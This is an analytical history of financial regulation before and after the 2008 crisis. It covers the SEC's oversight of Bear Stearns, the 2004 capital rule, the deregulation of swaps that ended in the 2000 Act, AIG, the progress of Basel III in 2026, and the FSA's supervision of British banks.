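The SEC ran the programme with about 25 people. About 13 monitored the firms, with a team of three for each firm, mainly through meetings, informal conversations and the firms' financial reports. Another seven carried out inspections. The Commission approved four of the five firms, including Bear Stearns, before its staff had finished inspecting them.

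### Bear Stearns

Bear Stearns joined the programme in November 2005. The inspector general found that SEC staff already knew that the firm's holdings of mortgage securities had been growing for years and exceeded its internal limits. They also knew that its risk managers were short of staff, sometimes lacked expertise in mortgage securities, and sat too close to the traders to look independent. The staff raised many of these matters with the firm but didn't make it change course. Albert Kyle, an economist hired by the inspector general, found no evidence that the staff had required or even informally pressed Bear Stearns to raise capital before March 2008.

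By its own figures, Bear Stearns exceeded the programme's capital requirement throughout, including in the week it collapsed. Yet its assets were about 33 times its equity, so a fall of just over 3 per cent in their value would have wiped out its shareholders. Both could be true because the requirement was based on risk-weighted assets. If equity had been the firm's only capital, a Basel ratio of 10 per cent would have implied an average risk weight of about 30 per cent or less. Some long-term debt also counted as capital, so the average could have been higher. The programme set no limit on leverage measured without risk weights.

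Its test of liquidity, a firm's ability to find cash when needed, was no better. The SEC asked whether a firm could survive for a year without unsecured loans, and assumed that it could always borrow against good collateral. Bear Stearns had doubted that assumption since at least November 2006, when it was running its own 60-day test and arranging committed loans. In early March 2008 it held $21 billion of liquid assets, up from $7.6 billion the previous May and above the required $5 billion. Then lenders refused to lend to it even against collateral, and within a week its liquid assets were no longer enough.

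On 14 March the Federal Reserve Bank of New York provided Bear Stearns with emergency funding through JPMorgan, a commercial bank, which agreed two days later to buy the firm. To support the sale, the New York Fed lent about $29 billion against a pool of Bear Stearns' assets, mostly linked to mortgages. Shareholders received $10 a share for stock that had traded above $170 in early 2007. The New York Fed eventually got its money back with interest, but the loan had exposed taxpayers to a large risk for a firm whose regulator had judged it well capitalised.

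The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, blamed the collapse on a sudden loss of confidence rather than a lack of capital. The inspector general replied that thin capital might itself have made lenders unwilling to lend. This seems right, because lenders worry much less about collateral and rumours when the borrower has plenty of equity. But the inspector general did not try to establish what caused the collapse, so the audit does not prove that better supervision would have saved the firm.

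By late September Lehman Brothers was bankrupt, Merrill Lynch had agreed to sell itself to Bank of America, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were becoming bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve. Cox closed the programme on 26 September. In the SEC's *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008), he concluded that "voluntary regulation does not work" and that the firms' freedom to withdraw had weakened the programme from the start.

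Duffie, a finance professor at Stanford, quotes Richard Spillenkothen, who directed banking supervision at the Federal Reserve Board until 2006. Spillenkothen thought that career supervisors at the Fed and the other agencies had failed, as the SEC had, to identify and prevent the build-up of extreme leverage. Mandatory supervision by a larger agency would have been an improvement, but the Fed's record before the crisis suggests that it might not have been enough.

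### Did the 2004 rule raise leverage?

A popular account of the crisis puts much more blame on the SEC. According to this account, a rule had limited investment banks' debts to 12 times their capital until the SEC abolished it in 2004, and leverage then shot up to 30 or more. Lee Pickard, a former SEC official who had helped draft the original rule, published a similar criticism in August 2008. The *New York Times* and several eminent economists, including Joseph Stiglitz and Alan Blinder, repeated the story.

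Andrew Lo, an economist at MIT, disputed the claim that the SEC had loosened a 12-to-1 leverage limit in 2004. His 2012 review of 21 books about the crisis relied largely on a 2009 speech by Erik Sirri, who had run the SEC division responsible for the programme. Sirri explained that the net capital rule required a broker-dealer to calculate both how much capital it needed and how much it had. The amendments mainly changed the second calculation and left the 12-to-1 restriction, which was part of the first, unchanged. The SEC also hadn't loosened any limit on the holding companies, since there had never been one.

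The old rule was a poor restraint on leverage. According to the inspector general, a broker-dealer could either keep its debts below 15 times its net capital (12 was an early-warning level) or choose a different test. That test required capital of 2 per cent of certain items, chiefly money that customers owed the firm, and set no limit on total debt.

The leverage figures also fit the popular account poorly. The GAO's *Financial Crisis Highlights Need to Improve Oversight of Leverage at Financial Institutions* (2009), a study by Congress's audit office, examined four of the five holding companies. Three had assets of at least 28 times equity at the end of 1998, a higher ratio than each had at the end of 2006. Lo adds that Bear Stearns was above 28 to 1 in 1998. Naked Capitalism's *Debunking the Myth That an SEC Capital Rule Change Helped Cause the Crisis* (2012), a post on a financial blog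 usually hostile to Wall Street, made the same point about leverage in the late 1990s.

Kwak (2012), in *What Did the SEC Really Do in 2004?*, accepts that the permitted ratio did not change but objects that the SEC changed how firms measured the capital used in it. A broker-dealer had to make deductions from its capital for the risk of its securities. The SEC estimated that firms using their own models to calculate these deductions would reduce them by about 40 per cent on average.

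A broker-dealer with $10 billion of capital before deductions and standard deductions of $5 billion has $5 billion of net capital. If the deductions are 40 per cent smaller, or $3 billion, its net capital is $7 billion, although its business has not changed. Its parent can then take out $2 billion to support borrowing elsewhere in the group, and the broker-dealer will still have $5 billion of net capital. Leverage in the group could therefore rise even though no regulator had changed a leverage limit.

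Kwak also points out that leverage rose at every one of the firms after 2004. He doesn't find the comparison with 1998 reassuring, because the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management collapsed that year and caused alarm throughout the financial system. He admits he cannot tell how much the rule contributed, and thinks it may not have been much.

The story that the SEC lifted a 12-to-1 leverage cap is false. Kwak's narrower claim, that the rule freed some capital the firms could use to expand, is almost certainly true, because the SEC advertised this as one of the rule's benefits. How much of that capital they used is unknown. The 1998 figures show that these firms could reach similar leverage without the rule, so it was probably a minor cause of their leverage. The SEC made a more serious mistake when it gained access to each firm's whole corporate group for the first time and chose not to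 limit the group's leverage.

### Basel III in 2026

After the crisis the Basel Committee raised minimum equity requirements and, in Basel III, adopted an international leverage limit much like the one American banks had long complained about. In 2017 it also restricted banks' use of their own models, which may not reduce a bank's risk-weighted assets below 72.5 per cent of the figure under the standard weights. Countries have been slow to implement this restriction, and competitiveness has been one of the main arguments for delay.

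In 2023, US regulators proposed a strict version that they estimated would raise capital requirements by 16 per cent at the affected banks. After intense opposition from the industry, a 2024 revision cut the estimated increase to 9 per cent for the largest of them, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*. In March 2026 the agencies rescinded the 2023 version and issued three new proposals, according to R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026). The new proposals set no date for banks to comply (Bautzer and Wilkes, *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*, 2026). On 1 December Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress that she expected a final vote by the end of the month (Schroeder, *Fed set to finalize 'Basel' bank capital rules by end of year*,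 2026).

American regulators have also relaxed the leverage limit for the biggest banks. They argue that a limit without risk weights discourages banks from holding safe assets, which was also the weakness of the 1985 rule. Bowman reported in October that banks were using the extra room to hold more Treasury bonds (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman says eSLR reform has boosted bond market function*). That is some evidence for the change, though banks could later use the same room to take on other assets.

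Some of today's competitiveness arguments concern domestic rivals. Wiener (2026), in *New Basel endgame rules will make banks competitive in mortgages again*, welcomes the revised American rules because they would improve banks' returns on home loans. Much of that market has gone to American lenders that take no deposits and do not have to follow bank capital rules. An international standard for banks cannot address this competition because it does not cover those lenders.

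In Britain and the European Union, competitiveness arguments usually point to American rivals. The European Union has applied most of the final package since January 2025, but in June of that year the European Commission postponed the rules on trading risks to January 2027, citing fair competition with banks elsewhere. Britain's regulator had already postponed its own version to January 2027. It announced the delay in January 2025, citing uncertainty about American plans, and said it had taken competitiveness and growth into account. Japan, whose thinly capitalised banks had prompted the first accord, applied the final rules to its large international banks in March 2024, before any of the others.

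## How the United States left swaps unregulated, 1987–2000

Bank capital rules did not settle who, if anyone, should regulate swaps themselves or the dealers that were not banks. In the United States the obvious candidate was the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a small agency that oversees the futures exchanges. The CFTC raised the possibility of regulating swaps in 1987 and again in 1998. The Treasury and the dealers objected both times, and in 2000 Congress took away most of the agency's power over swaps.

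### Swaps and the law on futures

A future is a standardised contract to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. Under the Commodity Exchange Act, futures had to trade on an exchange that the CFTC regulated. Privately signed futures were illegal, and courts would not enforce them. In 1974 Congress extended the act from farm products to almost anything with a price, including interest rates, but it never defined the term "future".

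Swaps appeared a few years later and did much the same job. A company with a floating-rate loan could fix its costs by selling a series of futures on Eurodollar interest rates, one for each payment date, or by signing a single swap. This similarity created a legal risk for dealers. If a company had agreed to pay a bank 5 per cent on $10 million in return for the floating rate, and that rate fell to 3 per cent, the company would owe $200,000 a year and its lawyers might look for a way out. If they could persuade a judge that the swap was a future, the company would owe nothing, but the bank would still owe money on whatever swap it had signed with someone else to offset this one.

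The CFTC increased that danger in 1987. After the futures exchanges complained about "hybrids", financial products whose returns often depended on the price of oil or gold, the agency proposed rules against them. It also subpoenaed Chase Manhattan and Wells Fargo, and a federal judge ordered Wells Fargo to stop offering certificates that the CFTC regarded as options on gold. In April 1988, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CFTC Urged to Scrap Ban on ‘Hybrids’*, the Treasury asked the CFTC to withdraw the proposal because it had also created legal uncertainty for ordinary interest-rate swaps.

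Nearly a decade later, the dealers' trade group, the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), gave a more dramatic account, telling a House subcommittee that in response "large segments of U.S. swap activity moved offshore" and some American firms stopped developing swaps entirely. Hawke, the Treasury's under secretary for domestic finance, repeated this to Congress as a warning in July 1998.

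Mark Brickell of J.P. Morgan, one of the largest swap dealers, had given more detail a week earlier at a hearing transcribed in the House Committee on Banking and Financial Services' *H.R. 4062 — The Financial Derivatives Supervisory Improvement Act of 1998* (1998). He recalled that after the CFTC's move, dealers shut down their new commodity-swap business in the United States or sent it abroad, but kept writing interest-rate and currency swaps at home. Much of the lost activity came back after the CFTC changed its position in 1989.

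This supports a much smaller claim than ISDA's. The part that left was new and experimental, and it never became large. At the end of 1998, commodity contracts were still well under 1 per cent of the over-the-counter market, and interest-rate and currency contracts made up 98 per cent, according to the main American financial regulators' report *Over-the-Counter Derivatives Markets and the Commodity Exchange Act* (President's Working Group on Financial Markets, 1999). ISDA may have been counting types of product rather than volume. Nobody can check properly, because official surveys of where swaps were traded began only in 1995.

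### The safe harbours of 1989 and 1993

In July 1989 the CFTC, now under Wendy Gramm, announced that most swaps were "not appropriately regulated" as futures. It promised not to apply its rules to swaps that met certain conditions, an arrangement known as a safe harbour. The parties had to tailor the terms individually and sign the swap as part of their business. They could not market it to the public, and they could not use a clearing house, which stands between buyer and seller and pays if either defaults, or a clearing house's system of margin (cash held as security).

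The last condition helped to distinguish swaps from futures, but it also meant that dealers who wanted to stay safely outside the futures law had to do without the main safeguards that futures exchanges use to contain a default.

A policy statement did not bind the courts either. In 1990 a federal court in New York found that certain private contracts for Brent crude oil were futures, so the legal danger was real. Congress responded by passing the Futures Trading Practices Act of 1992, which let the CFTC exempt a contract from the exchange-trading rule without first deciding whether it was a future. In January 1993 the agency exempted swaps between banks, sizeable companies, governments and individuals with more than $10 million of assets, but kept its powers against fraud and manipulation.

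The 1992 Act left one gap because it did not let the CFTC grant exemptions from a 1982 ban on futures on individual shares and most corporate bonds. If a swap on a company's shares was legally a future, it was void and the CFTC could not exempt it. The same doubt applied to credit derivatives, which pay out when a borrower defaults and which banks were just starting to sell in quantity.

### The concept release of May 1998

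Brooksley Born, a lawyer who had chaired the CFTC since 1996, thought the 1993 exemption should be reviewed. On 7 May 1998 the agency published *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (1998), a concept release, which is a request for comments that comes before any proposed rule. The agency asked whether dealers should have to register, hold capital, maintain internal controls, follow rules on sales, keep records and report to a regulator. It also asked whether it should loosen the exemption, for instance by allowing clearing houses for swaps, and how the location of trading had changed since 1993.

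The CFTC had some reason to ask. The notional value of the main types of swap was $28.7 trillion in mid-1997, two and a half times the figure at the end of 1994. Notional value is the sum on which the parties calculate their payments ($10 million in the company's case), and it greatly exceeds what they stand to lose. Congress's audit office put the market value at about 3 per cent of the notional value, or more than $860 billion. The office had also identified 360 substantial losses by users of derivatives. The CFTC promised that existing exemptions would stay in force and that any new restriction would apply only to future contracts.

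The same day, 7 May, Treasury secretary Robert Rubin, Federal Reserve chair Alan Greenspan and SEC chair Arthur Levitt expressed "grave concerns" about the release in *Joint Statement* (1998). They questioned the CFTC's jurisdiction and worried about legal uncertainty, but did not mention business going abroad. Greenspan also told a television interviewer that day that nobody would fully know how vulnerable the derivatives market was "until we have it really tested".

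On 5 June the three men sent Congress a bill that would require a study by the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, which consisted of them and Born. The bill would also stop the CFTC from restricting swaps until Congress next renewed the agency's authority, and declare that existing swaps on shares and corporate bonds were not illegal. Rubin had written in March that the Working Group would not carry out a much narrower study of sales practices, partly because it had no budget of its own.

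### Evidence that business was leaving

The relocation claim entered the public debate mainly through the hearings that followed. On 17 July Dennis Oakley of Chase Manhattan, which had the world's largest derivatives portfolio, told the House committee that without a solution his bank would move the business to "probably London". Brickell said J.P. Morgan would have to move some activity too, but George James of Morgan Stanley thought it premature to predict a response to a rule that nobody had yet proposed.

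Hawke went further on 24 July, testifying that some business was "already beginning to be shifted abroad". He based this on reports from market participants to the Treasury that dealers had begun to withdraw from selling specialised contracts to agricultural companies and that large corporations were delaying contracts on their own shares. A software company developing a product for derivatives dealers had reportedly chosen to do the business in Britain. Hawke named no dealer that had moved and gave no trading volumes.

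These reports came from people who wanted the bill to pass. Dealers were the people best placed to know whether business would move, but they also had good reason to threaten to move it even if they didn't intend to. The best evidence came from a customer, Susan Bies, who managed risk at First Tennessee, a regional bank that did no business overseas. The bank had just signed its first swap with an offshore counterparty because it couldn't find an effective hedge for a new product anywhere else. She found this rather silly, since the risk came entirely from American markets and the foreign contract added legal risks.

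Bies's example shows that at least one trade went offshore, but little else may have gone with it. The customer and the risk stayed in Tennessee. If the counterparty was the foreign subsidiary of an American dealer, which Bies described as one way of coping with the legal uncertainty, most of the dealer's profit and loss would have belonged to Americans too. American banks had used Nassau branches in much the same way to book Eurodollar loans.

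In *Concerning the Over-the-Counter Derivatives Market*, Born (1998) dismissed stories that swaps business was leaving the United States as "unsupported claims". Her staff had looked for signs of disruption and found none. On 30 July she told a Senate committee that, at the House hearing, officials from the Treasury, the SEC and the Federal Reserve had been unable to cite any evidence of disruption. This was an overstatement, because Hawke had cited several examples there, though they were second-hand.

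She also had a piece of evidence against the claim that business was fleeing the United States. The London Clearing House had recently applied to the CFTC for permission to clear swaps, and the agency was inviting comments on the application that July. Oakley had heard that a different London clearing house, which handled currency trades, had decided not to do business in the United States.

The market's growth does not show whether trading left the United States. Worldwide notional value rose by 11 per cent in the second half of 1998, to $80 trillion, which is hard to reconcile with serious disruption. However, the total could grow while the American share shrank, and London already traded more swaps than New York. Neither Hawke nor Born had figures comparing where new trades were made before and after 7 May.

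Greenspan had a more basic objection, which did not depend on whether trading could move abroad. He argued on 24 July that Congress had designed the Commodity Exchange Act to regulate grain futures and stop people from manipulating crop prices, so there was little or no need to apply it to financial contracts. Born replied that financial contracts already made up almost three-quarters of the trading on futures exchanges under the same act, which also covered fraud and the solvency of dealers. Greenspan accepted that swaps could go wrong, and predicted that derivatives losses would "mushroom" in the next downturn, but he didn't think this called for CFTC regulation.

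### Void contracts and costly rules

The dealers and the Treasury made two arguments together. One was that American courts might treat swaps as illegal futures and refuse to enforce them. The other was that regulation would make swaps more expensive in New York, so dealers would trade them elsewhere. Both arguments implied that trading would move to London, but the remedies differ. Congress could remove the legal risk by declaring the contracts valid, but it could remove the cost of regulation only by leaving swaps unregulated.

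The legal problem was real. Born herself testified that swaps outside the CFTC's exemptions might violate federal law and might also be illegal under state gambling laws. Hawke correctly explained that the CFTC could cast doubt on the validity of swaps on shares and corporate bonds merely by suggesting they were futures, and that it had no power to remove that doubt afterwards. A bank with billions of dollars of these contracts would understandably be alarmed by even a list of questions from the CFTC.

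At the 17 July hearing, Ken Bentsen, a Democratic congressman from Texas, tried to separate the arguments. He suggested to the bankers that they were concerned about whether contracts would be enforceable, and that they would not be back to claim that any future regulation would drive them offshore. But several witnesses that day also argued that regulation itself could lead firms to move. James expected more regulation to raise costs in the United States, and Charles Smithson of the Canadian bank CIBC said dealers would weigh differences in regulatory cost when choosing where to work. Hawke warned that firms could move if they found rules "too onerous".

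Congress could have fixed the legal problem without accepting that claim. It needed only to make swaps between large, experienced parties enforceable, whether or not they counted as futures, and to punish violations of CFTC rules with fines instead of voiding the contracts. Bank regulation already worked roughly this way. A bank that falls below its capital requirement faces action by its supervisor, but its borrowers still have to repay their loans.

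Even the Treasury's bill used separate clauses to validate certain swaps and to stop the CFTC from regulating, so Congress could have passed the first without the second. The law it passed in 2000 barred large parties from escaping a contract just because the contract failed to meet the terms of an exemption or exclusion. Congress kept this kind of protection when it brought swaps under regulation in 2010.

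Born made this compromise harder to reach. She opposed the clause that would have validated swaps on shares and corporate bonds, partly because it would have legalised private contracts while leaving the same contracts banned on exchanges. This was a reasonable complaint for a regulator of exchanges. But if she had asked Congress to guarantee every existing swap and then let her agency study the dealers, the bankers would have lost their best argument and had to defend the case against regulation on its own merits.

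Britain's experience also suggests that legal risk affects where swaps business is done less than the dealers implied. In 1991 Britain's highest court ruled that English local councils had never had the power to sign swaps, which made their contracts void and cost banks hundreds of millions of pounds. That was far worse than anything the CFTC had done to dealers. London was nevertheless the largest centre for swaps in 1995, when official surveys began.

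### What other countries required

If the CFTC had imposed rules, dealers would have compared them with those in London, Frankfurt or Tokyo. The CFTC's *Working Paper on National Laws Relating to Over-the-Counter Derivatives Transactions* (2000) reports a staff survey of 16 jurisdictions, conducted between January 1998 and March 1999. None left swap dealers entirely unregulated, but most waived many protections for sophisticated customers.

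| Subject raised in the 1998 release | Usual practice abroad |
|---|---|
| Registration of dealers | Required for firms dealing professionally in securities or futures, though definitions varied; not usually required for firms trading only for themselves |
| Capital | Required of authorised banks and investment firms, whoever their customers were |
| Internal controls | Expected of firms subject to capital requirements |
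| Sales practices | Mostly waived for sophisticated customers |
| Records | Required of authorised firms, with some details waived for sophisticated customers |
| Regulators' access to information on positions | Varied widely |

Britain regulated wholesale markets more lightly, and Australia let professionals trade in "exempt" markets closed to the public. Ontario was proposing to confine most of its protections to retail customers. Almost no jurisdiction required dealers to publish the prices of private swaps. The exception was Brazil, where the parties had to register them.

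So detailed rules on how J.P. Morgan should sell a swap to General Motors would have been unusual, and they might have sent some business abroad. Capital rules were less likely to do so, because a dealer that moved to London would normally have faced them there too. American bank regulators already applied capital rules to banks such as Chase, but many swap dealers owned by securities firms or insurers were not subject to any.

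The CFTC's staff warned that if a country like the United States raised its standards alone, firms might move to more "friendly" jurisdictions or write their contracts under another country's law. They did not estimate how much business would leave or how strict a rule would have to be to drive it out. They also pointed out that a legal system with little experience of swaps could create new risks for the firms that moved. That gave New York dealers a sensible reason to prefer London to Nassau, but also a reason to stay in New York.

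### Long-Term Capital Management

Two months after the July hearings, the market faced a small version of Greenspan's test. Long-Term Capital Management, based in Connecticut, ran a hedge fund, a lightly regulated investment fund for institutions and the rich. Its main fund was a Cayman Islands partnership. The firm had borrowed heavily to bet that the prices of similar bonds would move closer together, but they moved apart when Russia defaulted in August 1998. On 23 September, 14 banks and securities firms agreed at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York to put in about $3.6 billion and take over the fund, because they feared that if it failed, everyone would try to sell the same positions at once.

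No public money went into the rescue. But Born (1998) noted in *The Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management L.P.* that no federal regulator had received reports on the fund's over-the-counter positions. The CFTC had full information on the fund's exchange-traded futures because large traders had to report those. Even the fund's lenders apparently did not know how much it had borrowed from others.

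Born repeated press reports that the fund had borrowed about 100 times its capital and held derivatives with a notional value of $1.25 trillion. The first figure overstates the fund's original leverage, because by September it had lost most of its capital. The Working Group later found that the fund's assets at the end of August, more than $125 billion, were over 25 times its January capital. That ratio is still very high, though by then the big investment banks had quite similar ones.

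In May Born had said she had no view on whether new rules were necessary. By October she was convinced that regulators needed more information about the market. The episode supports her on this point and on requiring margin, since the fund had generally refused to post initial margin with its swap counterparties. It is weaker support for regulating dealers, because the fund was a customer. In most of the countries the CFTC surveyed, capital rules would not have covered a firm trading only for itself either.

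In October 1998, about four weeks after the rescue, Congress responded by barring the CFTC from making new rules on swaps until 30 March 1999 and freezing the legal status of existing contracts. The ban showed the agency that Congress opposed new rules, but it had little immediate effect because the CFTC had already decided on 24 July not to propose any before Congress returned in 1999, except in an emergency.

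Richard Lugar, who chaired the Senate Agriculture Committee, and his House counterpart asked the Working Group for recommendations, including its view on how likely regulation was to drive trading offshore. Lugar later told a Senate hearing that the request followed both the fund's near-collapse and the CFTC's hints that it might regulate swaps on its own.

### The 1999 report and the 2000 Act

Born left the CFTC in 1999. That November her successor, William Rainer, joined Greenspan, Levitt and the new Treasury secretary, Lawrence Summers, in a unanimous report that recommended excluding financial swaps between sophisticated parties from the Commodity Exchange Act. They also wanted to allow clearing houses for swaps, provided that a regulator oversaw them, which Born had wanted the CFTC to consider. In their letter to Congress they warned that legal uncertainty could damage American leadership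 "by driving transactions off-shore", but they gave no figure for how much business had already moved.

A two-page internal memo, *PWGFM Report on OTC Derivatives* (Williams, 1999), describes their reasons slightly differently. The memo summarised the draft for the chairman of the White House's Council of Economic Advisers. According to Williams, the recommendations rested on the view that the market should be free to innovate and grow without legal uncertainty or heavier regulation. He did not mention foreign competition. He noted that regulation might become necessary later, and that the draft did not say who would be responsible for it.

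Congress passed the Commodity Futures Modernization Act in December 2000 as part of a large spending bill, and President Clinton signed it. The act removed most financial swaps between large parties from the CFTC's control. It let the SEC police fraud in swaps based on securities but barred it from imposing reporting or other preventive rules. It also overrode state gambling laws that might have voided swaps. The Congressional Research Service's *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000* says this broadly followed the regulators' recommendations. But the act also exempted much private trading in oil, gas and electricity, although the regulators had wanted to keep commodities with limited supplies under the existing law.

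The competitiveness argument probably made the decision to leave swaps unregulated easier and more urgent, though it is much less clear that Congress would have regulated them without it. The decision-makers used the argument in public, and the Congressional Research Service reports that the swap dealers and the futures exchanges both presented themselves as vulnerable to foreign competition. But Rubin and colleagues had not used it in their first response to Born, and Greenspan would have opposed her anyway. Many people involved also believed that big companies and banks could look after themselves.

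### AIG Financial Products

American International Group (AIG), an insurer based in New York, became the main example cited against the 2000 Act. Its subsidiary AIG Financial Products had its headquarters in Connecticut, but Joseph Cassano ran the subsidiary's credit business from London. From 1998 the unit sold credit default swaps, in which the buyer pays a regular fee and the seller covers the loss if a bond or loan defaults.

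Suppose a bank owned $100 million of highly rated mortgage securities and paid AIG 0.12 per cent a year, or $120,000, to insure them. AIG thought the chance of loss was close to zero, so it treated the fee as almost pure profit. It did not have to hold reserves against the contract, as it would have for an insurance policy. But many of these contracts required AIG to hand over cash collateral if the securities lost value or if rating agencies downgraded AIG, so it could run out of cash long before any of the insured securities defaulted.

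At the end of 2007, AIG was providing credit protection on $527 billion of loans and securities. About $379 billion of that was for banks, mainly European, that wanted to reduce their capital requirements. Under Basel I, a bank with $1 billion of business loans needed $80 million of capital. If it bought protection from another bank, the requirement could fall to $16 million, because claims on banks carried a fifth of the risk weight of business loans. AIG owned a bank in France that could sell protection on these terms. The Basel rule therefore helped create business for AIG's swaps dealer, which had no comparable capital requirement.

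Other contracts, covering about $78 billion of securities backed largely by American mortgages, brought AIG down. AIG had stopped writing most new contracts of this type around the start of 2006 but kept its existing ones. As the securities lost value, the unit's customers demanded cash. On 15 September 2008, the day Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, rating agencies downgraded AIG, and it could no longer meet the demands.

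The next day, the Federal Reserve lent AIG up to $85 billion in return for a government stake of almost 80 per cent. Total official support reached about $182 billion. The authorities used part of this to pay AIG's customers in full for the mortgage securities that AIG had insured. Goldman Sachs, Société Générale and Deutsche Bank were among the largest recipients, so the American government was protecting European banks from losses on contracts that AIG had run from London. By December 2012 the government had recovered all its money and made a gain of nearly $23 billion. AIG's shareholders bore most of the final loss, but taxpayers had carried a very large risk in the meantime.

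Because AIG owned a small savings bank, the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), the federal agency for such banks, supervised the whole group, including its swaps unit. European authorities accepted the OTS in this role under the same directive that had pushed the investment banks towards the SEC. The OTS's acting director, Scott Polakoff, acknowledged to Congress in March 2009 that the agency had been responsible for supervising the swaps unit and had failed to see how dangerous the unit's mortgage contracts were.

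It is therefore unclear how much regulating swaps would have changed what happened at AIG. If the CFTC or another agency had required dealers to report large positions and hold capital, AIG would have found it much less attractive to insure $78 billion of mortgage securities for a tiny fee. A rule limited to trades made in the United States might have missed the London business, but AIG's parent company guaranteed the unit's debts from New York, and regulators could have attached conditions to that guarantee. But the OTS already had the power to ask about the positions and did not understand what it found, so giving another agency that power would have helped only if that agency had used it better.

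### The Inquiry Commission and the dissents

Congress set up the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission in 2009 to find the causes of the crisis. In its January 2011 report, the six members appointed by Democrats called the 2000 Act "a key turning point in the march toward the financial crisis". They argued that credit default swaps had encouraged investors to buy risky mortgage securities and had made it possible to create synthetic securities, which let investors bet on the same mortgages several times over. They also argued that when the market fell, nobody knew which firms owed what to whom, which made the panic worse. One of the six, Brooksley Born, was not a neutral judge of whether Congress should have listened to her, though that doesn't make the findings wrong.

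All four members appointed by Republicans dissented. Three of them, Keith Hennessey, Douglas Holtz-Eakin and Bill Thomas, accepted that some credit derivatives had concentrated and amplified losses on housing. They objected to blaming derivatives in general, since most were interest-rate and currency contracts that had essentially nothing to do with the crisis. They also thought the majority had put too much weight on American deregulation, because countries with quite different rules had also suffered housing bubbles and bank failures.

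Peter Wallison, who dissented separately, blamed government housing policy above all. He regarded AIG as an outlier and found no good evidence that swaps had spread losses from one failing firm to others. The credit default swaps on Lehman's own debt partly support his view, since dealers settled them in October 2008 with net payments of about $5.2 billion, far less than many people had feared.

The majority exaggerates in calling the act a "turning point." Most swaps had been exempt since 1993, and the CFTC had never proposed a rule. The act did, however, replace an exemption that a regulator could revise with an exclusion that only Congress could change, just before credit derivatives became a huge business. Wallison's count of failures is also misleading. The government stepped in to prevent AIG's default, so nobody can know how many of its customers would have defaulted too. AIG also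 lost some $20 billion in 2008 because its life insurers, which state regulators supervised, lent out their securities and put the cash into mortgage bonds. Swaps were a large part of the disaster, but AIG had made the same bet on mortgages in a regulated business.

The three officials who had opposed Born in 1998 later gave different accounts of their conduct. Greenspan told a House committee in October 2008 that he had been wrong to trust banks' self-interest to protect their shareholders, and that credit default swaps had serious problems. He added, incorrectly, that when the main debate began in 1999, the only derivatives were those on interest rates and currencies. Oakley had told Congress in July 1998 that credit derivatives were among Chase's fastest-growing products, and Hawke had listed them among the contracts whose legality was in doubt.

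Rubin told the *New York Times* in 2008 that he had long worried about derivatives and would have liked stricter requirements, but that the opposition was too strong. He had been part of that opposition as Treasury secretary, when he could have supported a study of capital and margin while asking Congress to protect existing contracts. Levitt, the most direct, praised Born in a 2009 television documentary, said the country had failed to heed her warning, and regretted his own part in that failure.

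## London and New York compete on supervision, 2000–2007

The swap dealers who testified in Washington in 1998 had named London as the place they would go. Over the next decade, politicians in each city cited the other to warn their own regulators. In June 2006 Gordon Brown, then Britain's finance minister, told bankers that Britain had been right to avoid the path that led the United States to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the strict accounting law that Congress passed in 2002 after frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Later that year, while the American exchange Nasdaq was buying shares in the London Stock Exchange, the British government hurried a law through Parliament to prevent a new owner from bringing in American-style rules. In January 2007 New York's mayor, Michael Bloomberg, and one of its senators, Charles Schumer, published a report in which they blamed American regulation for much of New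 York's decline and presented London's approach as better.

They admired the Financial Services Authority (FSA), which supervised almost all of British finance. In September 2007, depositors queued to withdraw their money from Northern Rock, a mortgage bank that the FSA supervised. A year later, the British government had to put public money into two much bigger banks, Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) and HBOS.

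### What Parliament asked of the FSA

The *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* gave the FSA four objectives: market confidence, public awareness, consumer protection and the reduction of financial crime. It also listed seven matters to which the FSA had to "have regard" while pursuing them. One was the international character of finance and "the desirability of maintaining the competitive position of the United Kingdom". The others included innovation and keeping burdens in proportion to benefits.

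This duty was legally weak, because the FSA could consider London's position, impose a strict rule anyway, and still comply. But although the act mentioned Britain's competitive position, it did not mention financial stability, which the FSA could consider only as part of market confidence. Parliament added a stability objective in 2010, after the crisis.

### How the FSA supervised big banks

Every two or three years, an FSA team assessed how likely a large bank was to cause trouble and how much harm that would do. It then sent the bank's board a letter, usually with a list of things to fix. Between assessments, the team met regularly with the bank's managers. A separate department checked the figures that banks filed on capital and liquidity, and alerted the team only if something looked wrong.

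The team did not have to ask whether the bank's strategy made sense. FSA managers told staff not to act as "shadow directors", according to *The failure of HBOS plc*, a 2015 report by the FCA and PRA, which replaced the FSA. This approach was "light touch", although the FSA never called it that.

From 2006 the FSA also offered well-run, cooperative firms a "regulatory dividend", which could mean less frequent assessments or a lower capital requirement. The FSA's *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011) called this idea flawed because it rewarded banks for controls that should have been the minimum. The agency's vetting of senior staff was similarly undemanding. Between 2001 and 2009 it refused four of about 51,700 applications for approval to hold important jobs in finance, according to the House of Commons Treasury Committee's *Banking Crisis* (2009). Another 75 applicants withdrew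 after the FSA started looking into them. The FSA checked whether candidates were honest and left the banks to decide whether they were competent.

The official inquiries give a fairly detailed picture of what this meant at the three banks:

| | Northern Rock | HBOS | RBS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisors | Three departments in turn | 5.5 in January 2005, 6 in August 2007 | 7 in January 2005, 4.5 in October 2007 |
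| Scheduled meetings | 8 from January 2005 to August 2007 | More than 400 from 2005 to 2008 | 119 from 2005 to October 2008 |
| Full risk assessments | Next one due after 36 months | 3 years 4 months apart | 2 years 7 months apart |

RBS had 226,400 employees in more than 50 countries at the end of 2007, or about 50,000 for each FSA supervisor assigned to it. The FSA had decided in 2006 to employ "fewer, better staff", and in February 2007 it merged the RBS team with the one for Barclays. One person then covered investment banking at both banks. That spring the two banks began bidding against each other for the Dutch bank ABN AMRO, so the same dozen people were supervising both bidders in one of the largest bank takeovers ever attempted.

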